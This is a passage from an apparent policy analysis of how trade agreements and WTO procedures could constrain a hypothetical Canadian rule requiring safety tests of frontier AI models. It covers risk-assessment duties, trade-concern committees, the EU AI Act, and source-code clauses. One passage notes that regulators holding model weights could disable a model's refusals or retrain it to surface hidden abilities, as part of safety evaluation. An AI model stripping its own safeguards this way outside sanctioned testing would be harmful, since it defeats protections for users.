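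The panel also ruled against bans that six member states had placed on products the EU had already approved. The countries relied on the exception for insufficient evidence. It did not apply because there was enough evidence for the EU's own scientific committees to assess the products, and they had found no such danger.

Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, but the American case is still on the WTO's agenda. The EU gave another status report on it in July 2026, which its diplomatic service published in *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026). In June, the Commission had put four draft approvals for genetically modified maize and soybeans to a committee of member states, which reached "no opinion" because there was no sufficient majority for or against. The Commission adopted the approvals on 29 June. The EU maintains that the WTO rulings do not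 cover its approval system. The products do get approved, although member states still can't agree on them.

### What the science test is for

The duty to produce evidence has a good justification, because governments have strong motives to find health reasons for keeping out foreign goods. The Congressional Research Service explains that the EU was reported to be holding large and costly beef surpluses in the years of the hormone ban, and that many European cattle farmers supported the ban partly because they feared cheaper American beef. If calling a ban a health measure were enough to justify it, any government could protect its farmers that way.

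Protectionist motive is difficult to prove, and in the hormone case a finding of it was overturned on appeal. Under a science test, the complaining government doesn't have to prove motive. The importing government must give reasons that outsiders can check, which it should usually be able to do if its health concern is honest. The test also gives smaller exporting countries some protection against larger importers, which can otherwise demand whatever they like.

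AI rules would raise the same suspicion. The example rule would mostly affect American companies, and Canada has AI developers of its own. If Canada set the threshold for "most capable" just above the size of its largest domestic model, the US government would want to know what evidence supported that figure, and Canadians should want to know too.

The test's weakness is that a government without a risk assessment loses whether it is protectionist or honest but badly prepared. This is more likely to happen to governments that have small scientific agencies or regulate a product whose makers hold most of the evidence.

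### What the test would do to AI rules

If a future agreement modeled on the USMCA's food chapter required countries to base AI safety rules on a risk assessment, much would depend on which of the two definitions of risk assessment the drafters copied. The definition for pests requires evaluating how likely the harm is, and WTO judges have held that this means a probability, not a mere possibility. Officials would find that very hard to satisfy if they could not say whether an AI-assisted attack has a yearly chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The definition for food contaminants would let them point to the potential for harm, so it is much better suited to accidents that have never happened.

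The example rule would probably pass if Canada wrote a proper risk assessment. Judging by the corn ruling, officials would have to name the hazard, such as guidance that helps a novice make a nerve agent, and describe how severe it could be. They would also have to consider who could obtain that guidance from the model, identify the experts they relied on, and answer earlier assessments that found little danger, including any by Canada's own agencies. Chapter 9 allows qualitative evidence. It also permits approval procedures that require a risk assessment before a product goes on sale, and the example rule is milder because developers need no approval.

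Stricter AI rules would be harder to defend. If Canada banned the release of any model above a certain capability until its developer proved it safe, a panel would expect evidence on the models covered and the harms Canada wanted to prevent. A general concern about advanced AI would resemble the EU's general studies of hormones. The panel might also ask why the danger began at that level of capability.

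Canada's best defence would be to call the ban provisional. The evidence on catastrophic accidents is thin enough that officials could plausibly say they were unable to complete a risk assessment. They would then have to gather more evidence, and the example rule's test results and incident reports would do that better than anything the EU had in place in 1989. They would also have to review the ban within a reasonable time. That could be difficult, because a study of one generation of models may be out of date by the time it is finished. A complaining government would argue that Canada was never going to complete its assessment. Canada could cite the 2008 hormones ruling, under which new findings can make old evidence insufficient, but no panel has applied that reasoning to a technology that changes every few months.

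The USMCA bans countries from stopping permitted imports merely to carry out a review, so a temporary halt of the kind some campaigners want for AI would conflict with it. Canada would have to present the halt as an emergency measure and show what the emergency was.

| Hypothetical AI rule | Closest food precedent | Likely result under a similar clause |
|---|---|---|
| Example rule, with a written assessment of named hazards | Approval procedures that the USMCA permits | Probably lawful |
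| Example rule, supported only by a collection of papers | Mexico's corn decree | Probably a breach, whatever the papers contain |
| Permanent ban above a set capability, justified by general concern | The EU's 1989 hormone ban | Probably a breach |
| The same ban on a provisional basis, with research and a review date | The EU's 2003 bans on five hormones | Uncertain; the Appellate Body never decided |
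| Licence required before release, with applications left undecided | The EU's biotech approvals | Breach because of the delay alone |

The last row may describe the most realistic danger for a regulator. A new AI office with few staff could easily fall behind on licence applications, and a model may be obsolete after a nine-month wait, so for the developer the delay would be close to a refusal. A rule like the example avoids this problem because it lets a developer release its model as soon as it has run the tests. The TBT Agreement already requires governments to complete mandatory testing and certification of goods as quickly as possible, so a licensing scheme for AI inside medical devices would face a version of this claim today.

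A government can keep its rule while a dispute runs, even if it eventually loses, as the EU did. But a clause in the USMCA would have more force than one in a WTO agreement, because WTO members have had no guarantee of a binding final ruling since the Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019. The USMCA corn case took sixteen months from the panel request to the final report.

### "Risk-based" and "evidence-based" clauses

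Trade negotiators already use wording that resembles the food rules. The USMCA's cybersecurity article says that risk-based approaches may be more effective than prescriptive regulation and commits each government to "endeavor" to use them. Some newer digital agreements use similar language about AI.

"Risk-based" usually means that regulators should put most of their effort into the most dangerous uses. The EU's AI Act is risk-based, and so is the example rule, which applies only to the most capable models. A duty to regulate this way could help a company that objects to a rule covering every chatbot. But the duty does not require a government to prove that the danger exists, and a government that has promised only to "endeavor" to regulate this way would be hard to find in breach.

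"Evidence-based" comes closer to the SPS Agreement, because a complaining government can ask what the evidence is, but the term has little effect without binding duties and enforcement. The food rules are strict because governments "shall ensure" that an assessment supports each measure, may not maintain a measure once its scientific basis has gone, and can face a panel if they break these rules. Chapter 28's existing provision on evidence says only that governments "should" have guidance on using good information. Changing that to a duty to base every regulation on a risk assessment would look like a small edit, but it would expose the example rule to the argument that defeated Mexico.

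Wording of this sort can spread quickly because negotiators reuse clauses that their governments have already accepted. Klotz and Appleton, in *Technical Barriers to Trade and Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, compared the texts of 160 trade agreements signed since 2000, 118 of which have a food-safety chapter. The USMCA's chapter shares more than half of its text with the CPTPP's, although the United States had left that agreement before negotiating the USMCA. Peru and Australia's 2018 agreement overlaps with the CPTPP chapter by 80 percent. A strict duty to support AI rules with scientific evidence could therefore enter a country's next agreement without much debate about whether it suits AI.

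## How governments question each other's draft rules

Formal disputes like those over beef and corn are rare. A government that dislikes another's planned rule usually complains in a committee first, and most complaints go no further. By late 2025, WTO members had raised 886 of these complaints, called specific trade concerns, in the committee that oversees the TBT Agreement, while only 11 disputes had produced rulings under the agreement. The counts come from *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (Lachmann, 2025), a study of how governments complain about one another's digital rules.

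The USMCA and the CPTPP have committees too, but their main subject is how governments make rules, not what any particular rule contains.

### The USMCA and CPTPP committees

Article 28.18 of the USMCA creates a Committee on Good Regulatory Practices, with officials from the three governments, including the central bodies that oversee regulation. According to the text that Global Affairs Canada publishes, the committee monitors how the countries carry out Chapter 28, compares their methods, considers suggestions from outsiders and can recommend improvements to the commission of ministers that runs the agreement. It cannot approve, amend or delay a draft rule. American officials could still raise the example rule there, but Canada would have to do little more than listen.

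Article 28.17 matters more for AI. It says each government "should encourage" its regulators to cooperate with their counterparts, and lists twelve ways to do so. One is to explore common approaches to evaluating and reducing risks, "including those potentially posed by the use of emerging technologies". Others include exchanging information about planned regulations, jointly funding research, relying on international standards, agreeing on formats for the documents companies submit, and sharing information about compliance, under confidentiality agreements if necessary.

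Much of this cooperation could help Canada. A small Canadian regulator could share the cost of developing tests with its American counterpart, or the two could use the same incident report form so that developers wrote each report only once. A confidentiality agreement might give Canadian officials access to test results that a developer had already given the US government.

The same list gives American officials arguments against the rule. It favours regulations that specify performance over those that specify design, so they could ask Canada to let developers choose their own tests. If regulators exchange plans early, as the list suggests, they may hear foreign objections before the Canadian public sees a draft. And if the United States has no federal testing rule, the easiest "common approach" is for Canada not to have one either. Canada's best reply is the chapter's definition of regulatory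 cooperation, which covers only the removal of "unnecessary" differences, and only while standards of public health and safety are maintained or improved. Canada could also decline the requests, because the list contains only recommendations, which are hard to breach.

The CPTPP's Committee on Regulatory Coherence, established under Article 25.6, had to meet within a year of the agreement's entry into force and meets as necessary after that. It can propose joint work on particular industries, which could in principle include AI, but it is supposed to add something that other forums do not offer. Article 25.7 suggests information exchanges, training and closer contact between regulators, and Article 25.8 tells the committee to find ways for interested people to contribute. Members report periodically on how they are carrying out Chapter 25, and other members may ask questions about those reports.

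It is unclear whether either committee has ever discussed AI, or how regularly they meet. The USMCA committee is supposed to meet every year unless the governments decide otherwise. It is also supposed to report annually to the commission, but Chapter 28 does not require anyone to publish the report. An AI company could send the committee suggestions, and outsiders might never learn what officials thought of them.

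| | USMCA committee | CPTPP committee | WTO's TBT Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Canada, Mexico, United States | All CPTPP countries | All WTO members |
| Meetings | Yearly, unless the governments decide otherwise | As necessary | Three times a year |
| Main subject | How governments make rules | How governments make rules, and possible work on particular industries | Individual rules, including drafts |
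| Record | Yearly report to the commission | Members' periodic reports to one another | Published minutes |
| Power to stop a rule | None | None | None |

### How a trade concern unfolds

Governments discuss individual rules in the TBT Committee, often while officials can still change them. The process usually starts when a government notifies the WTO of a draft. An exporter in another country reads it and complains to its trade ministry, which sends written comments or calls its counterpart. If the answers don't satisfy the ministry, it can put the draft on the agenda of the next Committee meeting as a specific trade concern.

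At the meeting, the complaining government sets out its objections, and other members may support it. The objections may be procedural, such as a claim that the comment period was too short, or substantive, such as a claim that the rule discriminates or restricts trade more than it needs to. The government responsible for the rule then replies. The Committee does not vote or decide who is right. If the complaining government is still unhappy, it can raise the concern again four months later and as often as it likes after that. It can also take the matter to a more senior WTO council or start a formal dispute, although a dispute does not require going to the Committee first.

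Only a minority of notified rules prompt a trade concern. Da Fonseca Azevedo counted around 500 notified measures on digital products by July 2024 and 51 trade concerns about such products, or roughly one concern for every ten measures.

Governments rarely report the outcome of a concern, so it is hard to know how many the Committee settles. In Lachmann's figures, only 25 of the 886 concerns were officially recorded as resolved or partially resolved. In the WTO's food-safety committee, more than half of the concerns had one of those labels. That committee also has a procedure, adopted in 2014, in which a facilitator helps two governments reach a solution by a deadline and then reports on the result. Da Fonseca Azevedo considers this procedure better than the TBT Committee's looser method.

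The Council for Trade in Goods, which oversees the TBT Committee, recently began asking its members about the outcomes of trade concerns. According to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026), governments had reported 85 of the council's 241 concerns (35 percent) as fully or partially resolved by the end of October 2026. Lachmann's figure from the previous year's report was "close to half", but the WTO has since changed its method to rely only on the complaining government's account. The figures also don't show whether a concern was resolved because the rule changed or because the complaining government came to accept it.

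### REACH: the largest campaign against a draft law

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, drew one of the largest foreign campaigns against any draft regulation. Before REACH, European companies had to test new chemicals but not the roughly 100,000 that had been on the market before 1981. The European Commission proposed ending that exemption in a 2001 white paper. Under REACH, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data in order to sell it. Like the example rule, REACH requires the company rather than the regulator to produce the evidence.

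American chemical companies and the US government opposed the plan. In 2004 the staff of Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, published internal documents showing how closely the Bush administration had worked with the industry. In a cable in Secretary of State Colin Powell's name, the State Department told American embassies to raise objections with European governments. The administration argued that the system would be costly and unworkable, and that it should set priorities by a chemical's risk instead of by the volume a company sold.

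The Commission published a draft for consultation in May 2003 and received more than 6,000 responses. The formal proposal that October was much milder. It exempted polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, from registration, dropped the requirement for full safety reports on substances made in amounts under 10 tonnes, and reduced the duties of companies that only use chemicals. The Commission's estimate of direct costs to the chemical industry fell from €12.6 billion to €2.3 billion.

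Washington had asked for many of these concessions, but so had European industry. A study for the main German industry federation warned that, in the worst case, the plan could eliminate more than two million jobs in Germany. In September 2003 the leaders of Britain, France and Germany wrote jointly to the Commission's president to say that the draft threatened the competitiveness of European industry. The Commission had far more reason to worry about those three governments than about the American embassy, because it needed their votes. American lobbying may have strengthened those governments' resolve, but nobody can cleanly separate the effects of two campaigns that pushed in the same direction.

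The WTO procedure probably had even less influence on that stage. Members began raising the plan in the TBT Committee in 2003, but the EU had already made the largest cuts by January 2004, when it formally notified its proposal and opened the period for written comments.

The foreign campaign continued for three more years. More than two dozen governments eventually raised objections in the Committee, and in June 2006 the missions of the United States and about a dozen other countries jointly urged the European Parliament to change the text. Before adopting the law that December, Parliament and the member states reduced the test data required for many substances sold in small amounts. They also made companies that register the same substance share their data, an idea from Britain and Hungary. Other changes made the law stricter. For example, a company that wants permission to keep using one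 of the most dangerous chemicals must submit a plan to replace it if a suitable alternative exists.

The registration duty and the volume thresholds the Americans had objected to both survived. Gruszczynski, a trade-law scholar who studied the TBT Committee's discussions of REACH, concluded in 2013 that the EU's internal process played the most prominent role and that a trade concern contributes at most to amendments "limited primarily to secondary and technical issues" (quoted in Lachmann).

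Complaints about REACH, the EU's chemicals law, continued for about a decade after it took effect in 2007. One was that foreign manufacturers could not register a substance themselves and had to rely on an importer or appoint a representative in the EU. That rule remains, and no government has brought a WTO case against REACH.

The nearly six years between the white paper and the law are a poor measure of how much foreign objections delayed it, because the EU was replacing some forty older laws and its own institutions disagreed about how. The case suggests that foreign objections count for most when a strong domestic industry shares them. Canada has fewer frontier developers than Europe has chemical companies, so American objections to the example rule would have less domestic support. However, Canada depends on the American market much more than the EU does.

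### The USMCA's chemicals annex

The USMCA's annex on chemical substances, Annex 12-A, closely resembles the American objection to REACH. In it, the three governments agree to "endeavor" to use a risk-based approach when they assess particular chemicals. Where appropriate, they also try to align their risk assessment methods and risk management measures, provided that this does not stop any country from reaching the level of protection it wants.

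These commitments require governments only to try, and they explicitly allow exceptions. Trade associations invoked the annex when they protested against Canada's plastics ban, but Canada went ahead with the ban. Still, an American official who wants Canada to match an American method can cite the annex as a shared commitment rather than just ask a favour.

A similar annex on AI would be easy to draft, and the example rule could probably comply with it, since the rule is already risk-based in the loose sense. The clause on alignment would put pressure on the rule if American agencies settled on one set of tests and Canada wanted another. A country that expected to test for different dangers should ask for the escape clause used in the chemicals annex.

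### Complaints about digital rules

Lachmann's study provides the best evidence on how these discussions go for AI rules. It covers trade concerns about the intangible side of products, such as software, data and security functions, and excludes those that dealt only with hardware, labelling or the location of test laboratories. By the summer of 2025, Lachmann had found 47 such concerns in the TBT Committee, 25 of them raised since 2020. A keyword search with broader criteria gave da Fonseca Azevedo a slightly higher count. Lachmann also found 12 concerns in other WTO bodies, half of which overlapped with those in the TBT Committee.

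All but one of the 47 concerns involved China, the EU or the United States, as either target or complainant. China had to defend its rules in 19 cases and the EU in 16. China raised 14 of the 16 concerns about EU rules, one of them after South Korea had already raised it, and the United States raised the other two. The United States complained often but had to defend its own rules only three times, which Lachmann connects to its market-driven approach and lack of comprehensive digital rules.

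In the study, Canada repeatedly joined the United States, the EU and Japan in objecting to Chinese cybersecurity measures, and it was not the target of any of the 47 complaints. The example rule could put Canadian officials in the unfamiliar position of answering such objections.

Many of these exchanges are repetitive. Lachmann calls a concern "eternal" if governments raise it at every meeting for at least five years without settling it or starting a dispute. Between 2017 and November 2025, governments raised China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times and its Encryption Law 27 times. An older complaint about Chinese rules on information security came up 37 times between 2011 and 2023. In three discussions at a June 2018 meeting, both sides mostly referred back to what they had said at the previous meeting.

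Governments repeat complaints because doing so obliges the other side to keep justifying its rule, and because silence might look like acceptance. Repeating a complaint also shows companies at home that their government is doing something, and it costs much less than a lawsuit. A lawsuit may settle nothing, because a government that loses before a panel can appeal to the defunct Appellate Body and leave the ruling unresolved.

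Lachmann suggests another reason, which seems especially relevant to AI. A government may not want a ruling against a policy it might later adopt itself. The United States could dislike a Canadian testing rule and still hesitate to seek a ruling that such rules are illegal, particularly while its own states have similar ones.

### China's complaint about the EU AI Act

The EU notified its proposed AI Act to the WTO in November 2021, about seven months after the Commission had published it. China raised a trade concern with eight points in March 2022. Among other things, it considered the definition of an AI system too broad and wanted the EU to drop a power that would let market authorities demand a system's source code. In November 2022 and at meetings in 2023, China also questioned the procedures for checking that systems comply and the size of the fines.

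The EU answered China on the merits rather than objecting that AI models are not goods and that the Committee should not discuss them. Other governments have raised similar objections. South Korea once said that its standard for mobile internet software belonged under the WTO's services agreement, and China said that questions about cross-border data went beyond the TBT Agreement. According to Lachmann, governments have stopped making such objections in recent digital cases.

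The example rule mostly falls outside the TBT Agreement, but the United States or China could still raise it in a committee, which, unlike a panel, does not have to decide whether the agreement applies. Canada would look evasive if it refused to answer. Governments have become relaxed about whether the agreement covers the rules they question or notify. Kenya, for example, notified a code of practice for AI applications under the product category for electrical machinery.

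The table compares China's main requests with the law the EU adopted in 2024.

| China's objection | EU's reply in the Committee | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of AI is too broad | It is neutral between technologies and builds on the OECD's definition | Reworded and still broad |
| Authorities should not have access to source code | They need it to check high-risk systems, and must give reasons | Access remains, but only after other ways of checking have failed or proved insufficient |
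| Procedures for checking compliance are a burden | Providers follow the procedures in existing product laws | Same approach |
| Fines are disproportionate | They follow the model of the EU's data-protection law | Maximum up from 6 to 7 percent of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and down from 4 to 3 percent for most other breaches |

The source-code change partly met China's position. But European developers were also worried about their code, and the EU's own legislators negotiated the text, so there is little reason to think China's intervention decided the change. There is also little reason to think it decided the lower fines. Parliament and the member states deleted the list of techniques, which had included ordinary statistical methods, from the proposal's definition, but Lachmann considers the new definition hardly a response to China. By then, China had stopped asking for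 a different one.

Lachmann concludes that the EU used the exchange to clarify its law to others, not to take input from them. Da Fonseca Azevedo, who read the same minutes, calls the discussions superficial, with important questions but no real debate on the merits and no proposals for technical solutions. She also points out that governments often talk privately between meetings and that outsiders cannot tell what those talks achieve. The minutes may therefore make the procedure look less substantive than it is.

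The AI Act was a flagship law through which the EU wanted to show the world a European approach to technology, and this probably made compromise harder. Lachmann finds that discussion stalls most often over measures like this, in which a government has invested years of work and political prestige.

### AI on the Committee's agenda since then

The TBT Committee also discusses AI in sessions that are not about any one country's rule. In 2023 it held sessions on regulatory cooperation that covered AI, and in November 2025 it held one on standards for critical and emerging technologies. These sessions may matter more than the complaints, because governments that adopt the same international standard have fewer reasons to object to each other's rules.

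In November 2026 the Committee held its hundredth meeting. Special sessions that week covered subjects such as 3D printing and data standards, and members discussed 79 trade concerns, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). The WTO's meeting summaries do not cover every concern. The formal minutes do, so they will show whether any of the 79 were about AI.

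Britain, Australia and Canada also reported progress on their concerns about Indonesia's law on halal products. At an earlier meeting, the United States said it had resolved a concern about Indian food-safety rules, according to a WTO summary carried by Mercojuris. Lachmann's cases suggest that progress is less common where national security or technological prestige is at stake.

### What a complaint can change

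Governments have sometimes changed their rules after complaints, and the start date is one of the easier things to change. Other governments complained about India's security rules for telecommunications equipment 30 times between 2010 and 2020. India repeatedly postponed the measures to implement the rules, and Lachmann thinks the complaints may have been instrumental. If so, this is the clearest example in his study of a committee delaying a digital rule.

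A government may also narrow a rule's scope or abandon the rule. In 2009 China told the Committee that it had limited some proposed information-security rules to government purchases, so they no longer covered most private sales. In 2020 it announced that it had abandoned a regulation on the technology insurance companies use. Several governments had complained about both, but the minutes cannot show what Chinese officials would have done without the complaints.

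More often, the questions lead to a clearer text. The United States recently thanked China for explaining a rule on wireless charging equipment, but said some of its concerns remained. Sometimes the questions have no effect. When the EU required phones and other devices to use a common charger, the United States ended its complaint in November 2022 by saying that the EU had not taken its comments on international standards into account.

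If the United States raised the example rule at three meetings in its first year, Canada would have to prepare three sets of answers. Its officials might also learn of a real weakness from the questions and improve the rule by fixing it. For example, if the draft required reports of "serious incidents" without saying whether a failed attempt at misuse counted, both American and Canadian developers would ask. The procedure would not require Canada to wait for the next meeting before adopting the rule, and it could publish the final regulation while the concern was still on the agenda.

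A request for a later start date would be harder to handle, because it sounds technical and a minister can grant it without seeming to retreat. A six-month delay to a rule on AI models could exempt a whole generation of releases. Canada would do better to keep the start date and compromise on reporting forms and test formats, where foreign developers have a reasonable interest in consistency.

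## AI clauses and source-code rules in digital agreements

Neither the USMCA nor the CPTPP has a clause on AI. Such clauses appear in newer agreements and are still rare. Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025) reported that 2.5 percent of trade agreements mentioned AI. Of the 14 such agreements in the Asia-Pacific region, nine had provisions specifically about AI, and the other five mentioned it as one subject of wider cooperation.

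The AI clauses are weak, but many of the same agreements also contain a much stricter source-code rule, which could block some kinds of safety inspection. Canada has accepted a version of this rule in both the USMCA and the CPTPP.

### What the AI clauses promise

In Article 8.2 of the *Text of the DEPA*, published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, governments "recognise" the importance of ethical frameworks for AI and "acknowledge the benefits" of aligning them internationally. They "shall endeavour to promote" the adoption of such frameworks and "shall endeavour to take into consideration" recognised principles such as transparency and fairness.

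The clause mentions alignment only among the things that governments acknowledge, so it does not require them to align their rules. The example rule would easily fit the clause, since a testing requirement is itself a framework for the safe use of AI. A trading partner could cite the alignment language in a meeting, but it would have trouble building a case on it.

DEPA excludes four articles from its dispute procedures. They cover discrimination against digital products, encryption, data flows and the location of computers, the subjects digital exporters care most about. Oddly, the AI clause is not excluded, so it is formally enforceable, although a complaining government would have to prove that the other side had not tried to comply.

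Canada is not yet a member but was one of eight applicants in September 2026, the month Costa Rica joined, according to the ministry's page *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)*. If Canada is admitted, the treaty's ordinary transparency duties will matter more to AI regulators than Article 8.2. A member must answer another member's questions about any actual or proposed measure. Before mediation starts, it has 20 days to reply to a written request for information or explain why it needs longer. South Korea, a member since 2024, could therefore get written answers about the example rule faster than it could through the WTO's TBT Committee. Mediators may not review a draft rule, but the article on the scope of disputes covers proposed measures, so in theory a member could go to arbitration before a rule was final. The United States, home of most of the companies concerned, has not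 joined.

Singapore's 2020 agreement with Australia uses somewhat firmer wording. The two governments "shall cooperate" by sharing research and industry practices on AI and its governance, though they again only "endeavour" to develop governance frameworks together. Singapore's agreement with South Korea has similar wording. Its agreement with Britain treats AI as one of several emerging technologies and favours risk-based regulation built on industry-led standards. A developer could cite that phrase to argue that Singapore or Britain should accept the company's own safety framework instead of writing a rule, but the wording is too weak to require either government to agree.

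The UK government's *UK Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (2023) suggests cooperating through memoranda of understanding and joint projects. Much of the practical work on AI probably happens through such memoranda, which no tribunal can enforce. The EU relied even more on non-binding arrangements. It dealt with AI mainly in a 2023 digital partnership with Singapore, and kept its binding 2025 digital trade agreement for firmer commitments, including those on source code.

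The newest agreement is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed in Manila on 14 November 2026. Cepeda (2026) reports in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that it is legally binding, sets common rules on subjects including AI, and takes effect 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027. Countries that are ready can start on a project, and others can join later. Before the signing, Japan's trade-promotion agency, JETRO (2026), described the AI provisions as cooperation and exchange of good practice without binding obligations, partly because most ASEAN members have no AI regulations to align.

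Outsiders could not check that description when ministers signed. *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact* (Liang, 2026) reported calls in September for ASEAN to release the text. The day after the signing, two Philippine labour groups made the same demand, and one also wanted an independent impact assessment (Damicog, 2026, *Labor groups slam lack of transparency of DEFA signing*).

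### The source-code rule in the USMCA

Source code is the text that programmers write to tell a computer what to do. Companies usually protect it as a trade secret and fear that a government will demand it as a condition of entering a market, then pass it to a local rival. In 2014, for example, China's banking regulator issued guidelines that would have made technology suppliers file source code with the authorities. The regulator suspended the guidelines the next year after foreign companies and governments protested.

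Article 19.16 of the USMCA bars a government from requiring the transfer of, or access to, source code owned by a person of another USMCA country as a condition for the "import, distribution, sale or use" of the software. The ban also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code", which the chapter defines as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. Because the ban covers access as well as transfer, Canada could not avoid it by reading the code on the company's premises without taking a copy.

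The exception in the second paragraph allows a regulator or court to order a company to preserve its code and make it available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". There must be safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

The article protects American and Mexican owners of source code against Canadian demands to see it, but not Chinese owners. It doesn't apply to government procurement, so Canada could insist on seeing the code of any model it buys. Unlike the TBT Agreement, it applies whether an AI model is a good or a service. It is also fully enforceable. Disputes under Chapter 28 must concern a "sustained or recurring" failure, but disputes under this article need not, so one unlawful demand for code would be enough for a panel.

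### The CPTPP and later versions

Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, which dates from the TPP talks, is narrower. It protects only mass-market software, leaves out software used for critical infrastructure, and does not mention algorithms. A chatbot sold to the public would fall under it, but a model built to run a power grid would not. The article also allows governments to order a company to change its code to comply with the law.

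The CPTPP text gives regulators less room in one respect, because it has no express exception for investigations. Mahusin and Prilliadi (2025) warn in *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA*, a policy brief from an economic research institute for ASEAN and East Asia, that oversight may be hampered if regulators can order changes to source code but cannot inspect it.

Later drafters mostly closed this gap. The brief compares Singapore's agreements and finds that those with Australia, Britain and South Korea let authorities see source code for investigations, enforcement and legal proceedings. The EU–Singapore agreement also allows access before a product goes on sale, including for conformity assessment, the official check that a product meets legal requirements. The EU needed that wording because its AI Act lets authorities demand the source code of high-risk systems, the power China objected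 to at the WTO.

| Agreement | AI clause | What the source-code rule protects | Access expressly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA | None | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | A specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
| CPTPP | None | Source code of mass-market software | None |
| DEPA | Governments endeavour to promote governance frameworks | No binding rule | Not needed |
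| Australia–Singapore | Governments cooperate, and endeavour to develop frameworks | Source code | Investigations, enforcement and legal proceedings |
| Korea–Singapore | Similar to Australia–Singapore | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Investigations, enforcement and legal proceedings |
| UK–Singapore | AI grouped with other emerging technologies | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Investigations, enforcement and legal proceedings |
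| EU–Singapore | AI mainly in a separate, non-binding partnership | Source code | Checks before and after a product goes on sale |
| ASEAN framework | Cooperation without binding duties, according to JETRO | Text not public at signing | Text not public at signing |

### Are model weights source code?

A safety regulator would often learn more from a model's weights than from its code. The code that runs a large model can be fairly short and similar to what competitors use. The weights, the numbers produced by training, determine most of what the model can do. Officials with access to the weights could disable the model's refusals of dangerous requests to see what it would otherwise reveal, retrain it briefly to bring out hidden abilities, or study its internal activity.

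None of the agreements mentions weights, and the USMCA does not define source code. In ordinary usage, weights are not source code. Mahusin and Prilliadi describe source code as human-readable instructions written by programmers, and weights are neither readable nor written by anyone. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also lists code and parameters, which include weights, as separate components in its 2024 definition of open-source AI.

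In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared training data and network design to source code, and training to compiling that code into a finished program. The weights would then be the finished program, which software companies have always given to customers, and the source-code rule would protect only the training data and network design. But negotiators in 2018 probably did not think of training data as source code.

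A complaining government would rely on the reference to algorithms. It could argue that a trained model carries out a defined sequence of calculations to obtain a result, and that the weights determine every step. The weakness of this argument is that the treaty protects an algorithm "expressed in that source code", while a trained model's calculations are expressed mostly in the weights, which the code only loads. The government could then fall back on the purpose of the rule, since negotiators wanted to stop governments from forcing companies to hand over their most valuable secrets, which for an AI developer are the weights.

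The literal reading seems stronger, so a demand for weights probably does not breach Article 19.16. But no panel has interpreted the article, and treaty interpreters have to consider purpose as well as wording. Regulators have an easier argument under the CPTPP, which does not protect algorithms.

Even if Canada is right about source code, another chapter could apply. The USMCA's investment chapter bars a government from forcing a foreign investor to transfer "a particular technology, a production process, or other proprietary knowledge" to a person in its territory. A developer with a Canadian office might invoke this if Canada ordered it to give its weights to a private testing company in Toronto. The clause is less likely to cover a transfer to a government laboratory, because it is unclear whether a department counts as a "person".

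### Which parts of the example rule are safe

The rule as written requires very little that these provisions protect, because officials receive test results and incident reports but never see code. Canada could go further and have its own staff test each model through the interface that customers use, since using software does not give them access to its source code.

Documentation requirements need a little care. If the department also demanded a full description of how a company trained its model, a lawyer could argue that it was demanding an algorithm. A summary of methods is unlikely to cause trouble, but a description detailed enough for a competitor to follow might.

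The exception most clearly covers an inspection after an incident. Suppose a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, and the department orders the American developer to preserve the relevant code and show it to two named inspectors under a duty of secrecy. The order would be part of a specific investigation by a regulator, with safeguards. A British developer would come under the CPTPP, which has no such exception, but Canada could reply that it was investigating an incident, not setting a condition of sale. Malaysia, which also belongs to the CPTPP, has a comparable power. According to Mahusin and Prilliadi, its criminal procedure law lets investigators with a magistrate's warrant compel access to encrypted data, including source code where necessary.

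Suppose instead that Canada required every developer to deposit its source code before each release. That would be a fairly plain condition of sale, and a standing duty on all companies is hard to call a "specific" inspection. Canada might argue that it only fines companies that refuse and never bars their models from the market. A panel would probably not accept this, because a duty that every seller must meet or be fined for breaching works as a condition of sale.

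In an intermediate case, officials might want to see one model's code because its test results worried them. The exception does not require that harm has occurred or that the product is already on sale. "Examination" is a broad word, and examining one named model for a recorded reason is specific. Canada should be able to defend such a request, but it could not do so honestly if it found a reason to examine every model.

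Third-party audits raise a different problem, because the exception covers code made available "to the regulatory body" and a private auditor is not a regulatory body. A law that required an annual audit with full access to code would be at risk even if the auditor kept the code confidential. Canada has two ways around this. It could require the audit and let the developer and auditor agree by contract what the auditor sees, so that the government itself never demands code. Or the department could appoint the auditor to act on its behalf in a particular inspection, which fits the exception better but would be difficult to do routinely.

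The table shows the likely results, before any general exception that Canada might plead. "Safe" means that a complaint would very likely fail.

| Requirement | American developer (USMCA) | British or Japanese developer (CPTPP) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests its model and reports the results | Safe | Safe |
| Officials test the model through its ordinary interface | Safe | Safe |
| Officials inspect code after an incident | Safe, with safeguards | Defensible; no express exception |
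| Officials examine one model's code after worrying tests | Probably lawful | Doubtful before release if the model is mass-market |
| Every developer deposits its code before release | Probably a breach | Probably a breach for mass-market models |
| Outside audit, with access settled by contract | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Outside audit with compulsory access to code | Doubtful; probably a breach if routine | Doubtful; probably a breach for mass-market models |
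| Officials get access to weights | Unsettled; probably lawful | Unsettled; probably lawful |

### Does the rule block oversight?

The consumer group Public Citizen (2025) argued in comments to the US Trade Representative that the USMCA article lets governments act only after documented harm, because it limits their access to source code and algorithms to specific investigations. Officials may also be unable to find grounds for an investigation until they have seen the code or the algorithm. The group added that the article makes AI systems harder to scrutinise before anyone uses them and restricts independent audits. It said these audits matter most in countries whose regulators have few resources.

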